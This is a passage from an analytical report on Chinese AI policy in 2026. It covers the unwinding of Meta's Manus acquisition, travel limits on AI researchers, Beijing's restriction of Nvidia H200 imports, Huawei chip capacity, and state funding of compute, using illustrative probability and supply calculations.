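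The advice against visiting the United States may instead have been meant to protect the founders of AI companies from arrest. Chinese officials had some reason to fear such arrests, because Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at Washington's request in 2018.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. The fullest account of its sale is a Chinese lawyer's analysis published by Chambers. Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, began in Beijing in 2022 and set up a Singapore company around 2023. It released Manus in March 2025 and within about two months raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees and said its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

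Manus announced on 29 December 2025 that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, but press estimates ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. Meta may have meant this to reassure Washington, but Beijing had little reason to welcome it.

On 8 January MOFCOM said it would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, overseas investment and data transfers. The Financial Times later reported that officials had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. On 27 April the NDRC announced that its foreign investment review office had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The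 office gave no reasons, and Chinese law doesn't allow an appeal. Zhou (2026) says in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under review rules dating from 2021.

It may seem odd that China could stop an American company from buying a Singaporean one. Chambers reconstructs the argument in a few steps:

- China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly".
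- Manus's founders came from China and did their early research there.
- The NDRC referred to the "Manus project" and not to shares in the Singapore company, which suggests that it treated the work in Beijing and Singapore as one continuous business.
- Meta's purchase would have put that business under American control, so officials could review it as an indirect investment in China.

The export rules would have been harder to use. Chambers points out that the relevant entry in the export catalogue covered speech technology and AI interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. That gap may be one reason officials proposed in October to add AI agents to the catalogue.

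The purchase was difficult to undo because it had closed in December and Meta had already absorbed Manus's operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Manus told users on 11 August that it would become independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that the company planned to delete data some users had created since the sale and let them restore it from backups two days later. By 1 September Manus had formally resumed independent operations under its founders. The separation could not remove what Meta's engineers had learned while the two companies were working together.

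The case is weaker evidence about frontier AI than its prominence suggests, because Manus had not trained a frontier model. One of its co-founders said in March 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Meta bought a popular product and the team that built it.

Beijing may have cared more about deterring other companies than about Manus itself. The lawyer writing for Chambers interprets the order partly as a warning to others, and objects to teams that use China's cheap engineers and electricity to build a product, then move abroad and sell themselves to a large American company. Officials were also investigating other start-ups that had moved abroad, according to Reuters sources cited by The Straits Times. A government that saw AI as infrastructure would also have good reason to stop such companies from leaving, because it would need them to turn models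 into useful products.

Yuyuan Tantian, a state-affiliated account, said in *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition* that the order was not a ban on going abroad and that international AI competition was entering "a white-hot stage". The second claim fits the decisive view, but people say similar things about competition in electric cars.

### Controls on deals and investors

The State Council issued a regulation on overseas investment on 1 June, and it took effect a month later. Earlier rules came mainly from individual ministries (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Lan, Wang and Xie (2026), in another analysis from Han Kun, note that the new regulation also covers individual investors and creates a security review for investments abroad.

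It also covers sending technical experts abroad and running training programmes there, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics said it was aimed mainly at Chinese companies and investors who might move sensitive technology out of Beijing's reach. A founder who wanted to copy Manus's move to Singapore would now probably face more checks at the start, before an American buyer appeared.

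Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, described the Manus sale as one trigger for the regulation, along with the legal risks that Chinese companies face from foreign governments. But the regulation applies to overseas investment in general, and China Daily's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) lists promoting such investment among the regulation's aims. James Zimmerman, chair of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought it was too early to say that companies would significantly change their relationships with Chinese partners.

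The evidence about foreign investment in Chinese start-ups is weaker. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) cites unnamed people who said the NDRC and other agencies had told several companies to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports* names Moonshot and StepFun among them and adds that ByteDance needed clearance before existing shareholders could sell to Americans. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

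China's securities regulator is also discouraging the company structures that make such sales easier. Withers, a law firm, describes a push for companies to list in Hong Kong directly as mainland companies, without an offshore parent. Foreign buyers often prefer an offshore parent because they can buy the whole business through it without dealing directly with the Chinese company underneath.

Refusing American money leaves Chinese companies with less to spend on chips and researchers. But Washington had already tightened its rules on American investment in Chinese technology, so Beijing was giving up less capital than it might seem.

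### How other strategic workers are treated

Officials were restricting travel by other groups long before they turned to private AI companies. The table combines the accounts in ThePrint and Newtalk.

| Group | Reported restriction | Main reason for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear scientists and key university researchers | Limits on foreign travel, which in some cases affect families | Sensitive work |
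| Senior executives of state firms and Party officials | Employer holds the passport | Position |
| AI experts at private companies | Approval before travelling | Individual importance to the country |
| Some AI and chip executives | Approval for spouses and children as well | Work that officials consider critical to national security |

Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) notes that passport controls are an old practice but that their focus on AI and deeper reach into private companies are new. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, calls the AI restrictions a new level of control over private industry.

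But officials may be intervening in private companies simply because that is where the experts work. Many of China's leading AI researchers made their names after ChatGPT appeared, mostly at technology giants or start-ups. The state can control a nuclear scientist's travel through a state employer, but it needs another way to control the travel of a researcher at DeepSeek. It would face the same problem in any strategic industry that private companies dominated.

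Chip executives seem to face much the same limits as AI executives, and Article 4 applies to every controlled technology. A battery engineer who leaked restricted cathode methods could face the same ban as an AI researcher who leaked a training method. This suggests Beijing regards AI experts as one of several strategic workforces, though an important one.

Officials reportedly choose researchers for travel restrictions one by one, which is the main sign that these researchers might be special. A government would do this if it believed a few people could determine whether a country leads or follows. Ding's theory of diffusion, by contrast, puts more weight on large numbers of ordinary engineers. But individual selection may also just be practical, because start-ups often lack the ranks and job titles that officials use to make lists at state firms.

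These restrictions are therefore only modest evidence for the decisive view. If a government with that view had an 80% chance of imposing them and one with the infrastructure view had a 55% chance (both figures are invented), the restrictions would raise the probability of the decisive view from 50% to 59%. The increase should be a little smaller because the reports are anonymous.

### Keeping the people and publishing the weights

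Some of DeepSeek's experts reportedly need permission to travel, yet in October the company registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

The two policies are consistent if officials think know-how is worth more than any released model. The people who built a model can build the next one. They know which experiments failed, how the company chose its training data and what it plans to try next, and much of this never appears in a technical report. Suppose a researcher moved to an American company that spends $20 billion a year on training and showed it how to get the same results with 20% less computing power. The company could then do work that would previously have cost $25 billion. It would gain much less from downloading a model weaker than its own.

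China also keeps its copy of a model when foreigners download it, but when a researcher leaves for an American company, China loses an expert and the company gains one.

Much of Beijing's conduct in 2026 fits this explanation. Foreigners can use Chinese models, but officials have become more careful about anything that would move the ability to make them out of China, such as a takeover or the transfer of a technical team.

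However, officials also let companies publish a lot of their know-how, as Moonshot did in its technical report on Kimi K3. If secrecy were the main concern, officials would presumably have stopped such publications before they worried about an executive traveling on a family holiday. The restrictions make more sense if officials mainly want to keep skilled people in China, whether or not their methods are secret.

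The two policies may also come from different agencies that never compared them. Bloomberg didn't say which agencies approve travel. A security official might see every foreign trip as a risk while an industry official welcomes foreign downloads, and neither would need a theory about what know-how is worth.

The pattern of refusals would help distinguish these explanations. If officials approved most conference trips but stopped people from taking jobs abroad, they would probably be trying to prevent emigration. If they refused conference trips and also began censoring technical reports, secrecy would be the better explanation.

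Beijing could have either motive without thinking AI will be decisive. A government that wanted AI in every factory and hospital would also want to keep the engineers who could put it there.

### The cost to recruitment

Bloomberg warned that travel restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit and keep staff, and that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. Because officials choose whom to restrict by their importance, a young researcher who expects to do well has a reason to leave before the restrictions apply to them.

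The travel restrictions may discourage Chinese researchers already abroad from coming back. China has gained a lot from researchers who returned, such as Song-Chun Zhu and Tencent's Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the restrictions ten leading researchers would leave China each year and 40 would return. If the restrictions stopped eight of the ten from leaving but discouraged ten of the 40 from returning, China would have two fewer leading researchers each year than it would have had without them.

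Blocking the Manus sale also makes it less attractive to start a company in China, since founders and investors can no longer count on selling to a rich American buyer. The rules on overseas investment could reduce the foreign goodwill Beijing hopes to gain from open models. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said the rules could make it harder for Europeans to access Chinese AI expertise and urged Europe to look for other partners.

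A government that expected the contest over AI to be decided within a few years might accept these drawbacks, because today's best researchers would matter more to it than people who might return in the 2030s. One that expected AI to spread slowly through the economy would have more reason to protect its future supply of talent. The restrictions are therefore slight evidence that Beijing is in a hurry. But officials may have underestimated the drawbacks, or the drawbacks may be small, since a system that approves nearly every request would do little more than let officials track their best researchers.

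## Why Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips

Chinese officials require companies to get permission to import Nvidia's best chips. American law kept the H200 out of China until late 2025, so the lack of H200s there before then wasn't evidence of what Beijing wanted. Washington then offered to allow sales, and Beijing turned most of the chips away even though Chinese developers were short of computing power. Kyle Chan had said that taking in as many H200s as possible would be a sign of a sprint towards AGI.

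### The H20 and the measures of 2025

Nvidia made the H20 weak enough to meet American export rules. Washington stopped its sale to China anyway in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, meaning hidden functions that could let someone track a chip or switch it off. American lawmakers had been calling for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

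The CAC announced that meeting publicly, but most of the year's other measures are known from press reports citing unnamed sources. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had offended Chinese leaders. He had said that America should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

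In September, according to the same newspaper, the CAC told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. In October the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking for Nvidia chips at major ports. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.

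Beijing gave up fairly little by refusing these chips, because Nvidia had deliberately weakened them. The H200 can do more than six times as many operations per second as the H20, so Beijing's response to it is better evidence of what Beijing believes about frontier AI.

### How many H200s got in

Donald Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. In January the US government began reviewing applications one by one and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. It approved 10 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But Chinese officials had told companies to buy only when "necessary", and in May Nvidia said it had earned nothing from the H200 in China.

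Beijing seemed to relent in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) relays a report that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy some H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. The total might be under 200,000, reportedly less than half of what companies had sought.

Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in the first deliveries, far below the limit of 100,000 each that Washington had approved. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, but it accepted Hong Kong because the city has its own customs system. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia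 chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

| | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| American ceiling, if all 10 approved buyers had the same limit as ByteDance and Tencent | 1,000,000 |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Reported limit on Chinese approvals, July 2026 | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Reported deliveries to several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

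If an H200 does about 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity, a company with 10,000 of them would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in China's draft export controls. A single cluster of 200,000 could do it in about two weeks. The chips that arrived could therefore support useful experiments and medium-sized models, but not quick training runs for the largest ones.

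The figure of 600,000 may be too high. Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each cost $25,000, that would be about 96,000 chips. But Nvidia may also have sold some in the previous quarter, or may not yet have counted all of the Hong Kong stock as sales. Either way, companies had bought many more chips than Beijing had let into the mainland.

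Beijing may not have been refusing all Nvidia chips. In October, Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported orders for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with American rules. But Stan (2026) wrote in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. The orders show that the companies wanted the cards, but it is unclear whether Beijing had agreed to let the cards in.

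On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed H200-family chips to China and had no current plans to resume. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. The absence of new H200 shipments after 17 November is therefore not evidence of what Beijing wants, though Beijing's treatment of the chips already in Hong Kong still is.

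### Slower now, stronger later

Every H200 that Beijing keeps out leaves a Chinese lab with less computing power this year, but it also creates an order for a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative. The order pays for the next design and gives factories practice at making difficult chips. Keeping H200s out also gives programmers a reason to adapt their software to Ascend. Most AI software runs most easily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and few engineers would spend months switching if they could have an H200 instead.

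Whether limiting imports is worthwhile depends on when China will need the computing power. In this example, with invented numbers, Chinese chips initially supply 20 units of computing power a year. If companies can buy freely, Nvidia adds 80 units a year and domestic supply grows by 30% a year. If Beijing refuses all imports, Nvidia adds nothing and domestic supply grows by 60% a year. If Beijing sets a limited quota, Nvidia adds 30 units a year and domestic supply grows by 55% a year.

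| Policy | Supply in year 2 | Supply in year 5 | Supply in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy freely | 114 | 154 | 356 |
| Allow a limited quota | 78 | 209 | 1,631 |
| Refuse | 51 | 210 | 2,199 |

A government that expected the decisive AI systems to arrive in two years would buy Nvidia chips freely, because refusing them would leave it with less than half the computing power it could have had by then. If it expected those systems in ten years, it would refuse the chips and end up with six times as much computing power as if it had bought freely. The two policies yield equal computing power shortly after year four. The quota gives up some of the long-term gain but greatly reduces the shortfall over the next few years.

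The example assumes that imports slow the domestic industry, which is the weakest part of the case for refusing them. If Huawei can already sell every chip its suppliers can make, keeping the H200 out doesn't increase its sales. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) quotes Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-control lawyer, who thought Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the country's computing gap in the near term. If domestic supply would grow by 60% a year with or without imports, buying freely would be better at every date. Defenders of the policy have to argue that guaranteed demand helps the industry more slowly, by making investors confident enough to build factories and pushing programmers off CUDA.

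Fear that Washington will cut off supplies doesn't fully explain the limits either. It is a good reason to build a domestic industry, but also to buy as many chips as possible while they are for sale, since a chip already in a Chinese data centre keeps working after an embargo. A government in a hurry would have done both. It could have filled its data centres with H200s during 2026 and paid Huawei directly to make up for the lost orders.

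To see what Beijing's conduct suggests about its expected timeline, suppose an observer starts with equal odds on three beliefs and gives each government these invented chances of restricting the H200 as Beijing did:

| What Beijing believes | Chance of restricting | Probability of the belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be decisive within about three years | 10% | 33% → 8% |
| AI will be decisive, but later | 60% | 33% → 46% |
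| AI is infrastructure | 60% | 33% → 46% |

The restrictions nearly eliminate the first belief and leave the other two exactly as likely as each other.

The limits also don't fit the infrastructure view perfectly. A government that mainly wanted AI in hospitals and factories would want plenty of chips to run it on, and the H200 can run models as well as train them. Refusing the chips hurts AI+ as much as frontier development. Beijing seems to have put self-reliance in chips ahead of both, at least for a while.

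### Hidden functions

The CAC's explanation, that American chips might contain backdoors, is plausible, because a state that depended on chips its rival could switch off would be vulnerable. This concern fits the guidance on government work and the rule for state-funded data centres well, since the information there is sensitive and an interruption would do the most harm.

Security concerns account less well for what happened to the H200. In July officials reportedly chose Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek to receive the chips for training, though a backdoor would be most useful to a spy in the country's best labs. Regulators also let companies keep H200s in Hong Kong, where a chip with a hidden tracking function would be no safer than in Shenzhen. If security had been the main concern, officials would probably have asked where the chips had come from and what data would pass through them.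 According to Feng, companies instead had to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs.

### Bargaining with Washington

Beijing might also have turned down the H200 to get a better offer. If it showed that it could do without the chip, Trump might have to offer a newer one or drop some other restriction. The two governments had plenty of opportunities to bargain. The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November was the third between Trump and Xi in 2026, and their trade truce was due to expire in January.

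However, when Chinese contacts made requests to the Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin in July, they most often asked for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, which would help China produce chips of its own design. These requests don't look like an attempt to get better Nvidia chips, but Graylin was reporting conversations, and negotiators may have asked for other things in private.

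If there was a bargain, it produced little. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved after the November meeting. Refusing the chips may have given Beijing some extra leverage, but Beijing had been discouraging purchases since August 2025, under several different American policies. A bargaining tactic would probably have changed more often in response to what Washington did.

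### How good Huawei's chips are

If Chinese chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's, China would lose little by refusing the H200, and the refusal would show only that Beijing was confident in domestic chips. Public statements give some support to this idea. In September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive called the company's Zhenwu V900 China's most powerful AI chip, and in November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the domestic chip industry was progressing very fast.

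Practitioners who use the chips are less impressed. At the Shanghai conference in July, they told Graylin that Huawei's were about two generations behind the leading international ones, and one described them as "less than H100", the chip that came before the H200. Labs also have to spend engineering time adapting their models to Chinese hardware. Graylin cites projections made for the US Congress that China will be able to make an H200 equivalent in 2028. The H200 was Nvidia's best chip until late 2024, and in 2026 the company was already preparing the second generation after it.

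Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting many of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips with shared memory and very fast connections, so they behave more like one large computer than an ordinary cluster does. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to speed up training, though much less effective at lowering the cost of each answer a model gives. His colleague Paul Triolo thought the system could be "a game changer" once leading developers had tested it. But the full version was not due until the last quarter of 2026, and Triolo expected Huawei's own model team, telecom operators and state-backed clouds to use it first.

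Triolo reports that Z.ai has already trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. But he expected Moonshot to keep training its main models on Nvidia hardware for as long as it could get enough, and to move easier work to Chinese chips first. Running a finished model is usually easier to move than training, because a chip failure makes a user wait a few seconds longer, while a fault in a training run on thousands of chips can waste days of work.

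Prices are perhaps the clearest sign of how Chinese buyers compare Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. By late October a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to one person cited by AsiaOne. Companies wouldn't pay that if Huawei's chips were nearly as good, and Beijing wouldn't need to keep the H200 out, because companies would choose the domestic product anyway. Officials may well be confident about domestic chips in 2030, but that belongs to the long-term argument described earlier.

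### Nvidia chips in other countries

The best reason to doubt that Beijing was sacrificing much is that Chinese companies could use better chips than the H200 abroad. The Asia Society reported that in July 2026 frontier training in China still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware reached through foreign partners. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that followed the H200, and the United States doesn't allow its sale to China. Triolo mentions an allegation that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

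Renting chips abroad could be legal. American rules already stopped the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies from freely buying advanced chips, as *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) explained in June. They did not stop Chinese companies from renting the chips, however. A cloud provider in Malaysia or Thailand could own them and charge by the hour, while engineers in Beijing sent it their code and data and got back a trained model.

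A lab that can use Blackwell chips in Malaysia loses little if it can't install H200s in Hangzhou, while Huawei keeps the orders from data centres on the mainland. The arrangement gave Beijing much of what it wanted from both policies, and it could have suited a government that thought AI would be decisive soon. If that possibility makes such a government 35% likely to restrict the H200, rather than 10%, the probability that Beijing holds this belief falls only to 23% in the earlier example, rather than 8%.

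The availability of rented chips abroad only partly explains why Beijing limits purchases. Renting was widespread, but it did not end the shortage, since companies kept ordering H200s and paying very high prices for the few that arrived. Rented chips are also easier to lose than chips in Hangzhou, because the United States can put pressure on the country where they are located and their owner can end the contract. A government in a great hurry would have wanted both the rented chips and the H200s.

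Washington then closed much of this route. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule, in force from 19 November, that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The data centres must identify their actual users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

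The companies' response shows how much the rented chips had mattered to them. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan Ho-him, 2026) reports that Lau told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad. The article also cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

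Beijing called the rule "economic coercion". Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Protesting the loss of Nvidia chips in Malaysia need not conflict with 600,000 more being held in Hong Kong pending permission, because the chips in Malaysia had never competed with Huawei's for a place in a mainland data centre. Any government would protest at a foreign rule aimed at its companies, so the protest alone is weak evidence of how badly Beijing wanted the computing power.

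### The exception for training

Under the July plan, officials were willing to let companies import H200s to train models, but wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for running the models. Analysts told Feng that this was a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the bottleneck in frontier training while domestic chipmakers caught up.

Beijing granted its scarce H200 import permits for building better models. If its main worry had been a shortage of computing power for hospitals and small firms, it could have imported the chips to serve them. Officials evidently thought that falling further behind at the frontier would do enough harm to justify an exception to import limits they cared about. This counts against the simplest form of the infrastructure view.

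Part of this has a more ordinary explanation. Chinese chips are easier to use for running models than for training them, so a planner with a limited quota of Nvidia chips would assign them to training even if both uses mattered equally. Running models may also eventually account for most of the demand for chips, in which case the exception left Huawei the larger market. Supporters of diffusion want some training too, because a country needs reasonably good models before it can spread them.

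The small size of the exception matters as much as its purpose. Officials planned to allow up to 200,000 chips but, as far as anyone has reported, had let in only a few batches of about 10,000 by November. They also issued import licences case by case, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The first two known recipients, ByteDance and Tencent, were giant internet companies with many uses for computing power. If Beijing had been worried mainly about frontier AI, it might have given DeepSeek priority.

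This is fairly close to what the hedging view predicts. Beijing let in enough chips to reduce the damage to frontier AI development but too few to threaten Huawei, under licences that it could expand or withdraw. The chips held in Hong Kong may also be a hedge. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington has already allowed their export, and Beijing could probably admit them within weeks. But they may have accumulated only because companies bought more than officials would approve, and no report shows that Beijing planned a reserve.

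The chips in Chinese warehouses have become more valuable to China since Nvidia stopped shipping and Washington restricted rentals abroad. If officials now release several hundred thousand chips to the leading labs, cheap access to chips abroad was probably an important reason for their earlier restraint. If they leave the chips in the warehouses while Tencent and others postpone new models, it will be much harder to argue that Beijing expects the next two or three years to be decisive.

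## Whether the state has concentrated money and computing power on frontier models

American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can get, but Beijing can still influence who gets them and decide where to spend its own money. If it expected advanced AI to be decisive soon, it would probably concentrate chips and money on one or two frontier developers. So far it has set aside much more money for chips and data centres than for stakes in the companies that train frontier models.

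### State money and private money

The central government's main AI fund has 60 billion yuan (about $9 billion). On 19 October 2026 an industry ministry official said the fund had invested in a number of good projects, but didn't name them. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists three direct investments on the public record: about 980 million yuan in DeepSeek, 1.4 billion yuan in the video model Kling, and part of a funding round for Moonshot. The trade account 战投观察 found about 16 investments by searching company registrations and press reports. Those with known amounts totaled about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9% of the fund.

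The fund was set up in January 2025 with a life of 13 years, so at an even pace it would have invested only about 13% by October. The figures suggest a normal investment fund, since a government in a hurry would have spent much faster.

The fund's stake in DeepSeek was 0.28%, far too small to control the company. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, led the round and kept control of the company. By October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more with Tencent's backing, according to Peng (2026) in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. That is roughly 80 times what the state fund had invested.

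Other state investors spread their money widely. The CAC's investment fund has at least 36 AI companies in its portfolio, by 战投观察's count, but only six make large models, while 13 make chips and nine make robots. Local governments invest too. TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment worth hundreds of millions* (2026) reports that state-backed investors in Hangzhou put hundreds of millions of yuan into Lee's company in October. Chen (2026) describes the state as the country's largest investor in technology start-ups in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, so it is hard to say how much of the total funding for Chinese AI companies is private.

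The state has set aside larger sums for hardware. Nearly all of the AI fund's money came from the third national chip fund, which the government set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) says the plan would connect the country's scattered facilities into one grid by 2028, run mostly by the state companies China Mobile and China Telecom, with at least 80% of the equipment from Chinese suppliers. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the NDRC didn't comment.

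| Money | Whose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | State | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | 13 years from 2025 |
| Third national chip fund, which supplied the AI fund | State | 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion) | Set up in 2024 |
| Data-centre plan | State-led; a draft | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Five years |
| Funding for Chinese AI companies | State and private together | Over 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) | First half of 2026 |
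| AI spending by China's largest technology companies | Private | Under $40 billion | 2025 |
| AI spending by the four largest American ones | Private | At least $350 billion | 2025 |
| Spending by American leaders such as Meta | Private | $725 billion | Reported in June 2026 |

Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) gives the funding total, and the Jamestown Foundation gives the 2025 comparison. The $725 billion comes from the Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore, and is about two and a half times the whole Chinese data-centre plan, which would take five years.

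The data-centre plan is more than 30 times the size of the AI fund, but Beijing describes what it is building as a utility. Officials at the Shanghai conference in July compared using the national computing grid to flipping a light switch (Zhang, 2026, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*). A government with the decisive view would also need data centres, but it would probably care more about who got to use them first.

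### How large the largest sites are

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They worked it out for Epoch AI in four steps:

1. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, about 286 megawatts in all.
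2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs from spinning fans. Three of the four seemed to be in use.
3. They used Huawei's estimated sales, with four months allowed for installation, to work out which chips were inside. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
4. They converted these into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, counting each 910C as about 0.76 of an H100.

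Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 36,000 and 141,000. If Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of that site's capacity. Epoch AI searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. It estimates that Horinger has cost $6.4 billion so far and expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

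Horinger is small beside Colossus 2 but big enough to train a large model. On the assumptions in the H200 example, the whole site would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in China's draft export controls in about five weeks, so Beijing wouldn't have to combine many data centres to train one model of that size. It would need far more capacity to match everything an American developer does, including running experiments before a large training run and serving customers afterwards.

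### Who has the computing power

Officials counted 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in China in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. The total equals about 2.2 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations, or 1.1 million if they counted the faster 8-bit ones. Horinger, one of the country's largest sites, had about 41,000 H100-equivalents at the time, only 2% to 4% of the total.

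Technology companies, telecom operators and local governments own the rest, and some of the computing power Chinese companies use is outside China. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign cloud capacity available to them in 2026 at about a million H100-equivalents. Beijing can't reassign a Malaysian cloud provider's machines, and Washington's November rule may soon cut Chinese companies off from many machines abroad. Exact shares are hard to work out, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the US government can't know how China uses its computing power unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

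Beijing is building a national network that pools computing power for many users at once. The planned network's online marketplace already has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers, according to Xinhua. If Beijing were concentrating computing power on frontier models, it would be turning most of these users away.

Combining distant data centres for one training run is also difficult. The chips have to keep exchanging results, and a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, thousands of times longer than it takes to cross a room. In December 2025 China switched on a test network that links 40 cities over about that distance. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the company Introl, repeats a claim that the network achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure may hold only for jobs that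 need little communication between sites.

Nobody has reported that Beijing has taken computing power from several owners to train one frontier model. The biggest domestic run to come up in recent debate is claimed by a single company, Meituan, which says it trained a model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether that was technically plausible.

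The national network could still be useful in an emergency. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), the industry ministry says it can now monitor computing power across the country. That would tell officials where the chips were if they decided to requisition them. This fits the hedging view, though any ministry trying to stop waste would want the same information.

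### The new national system

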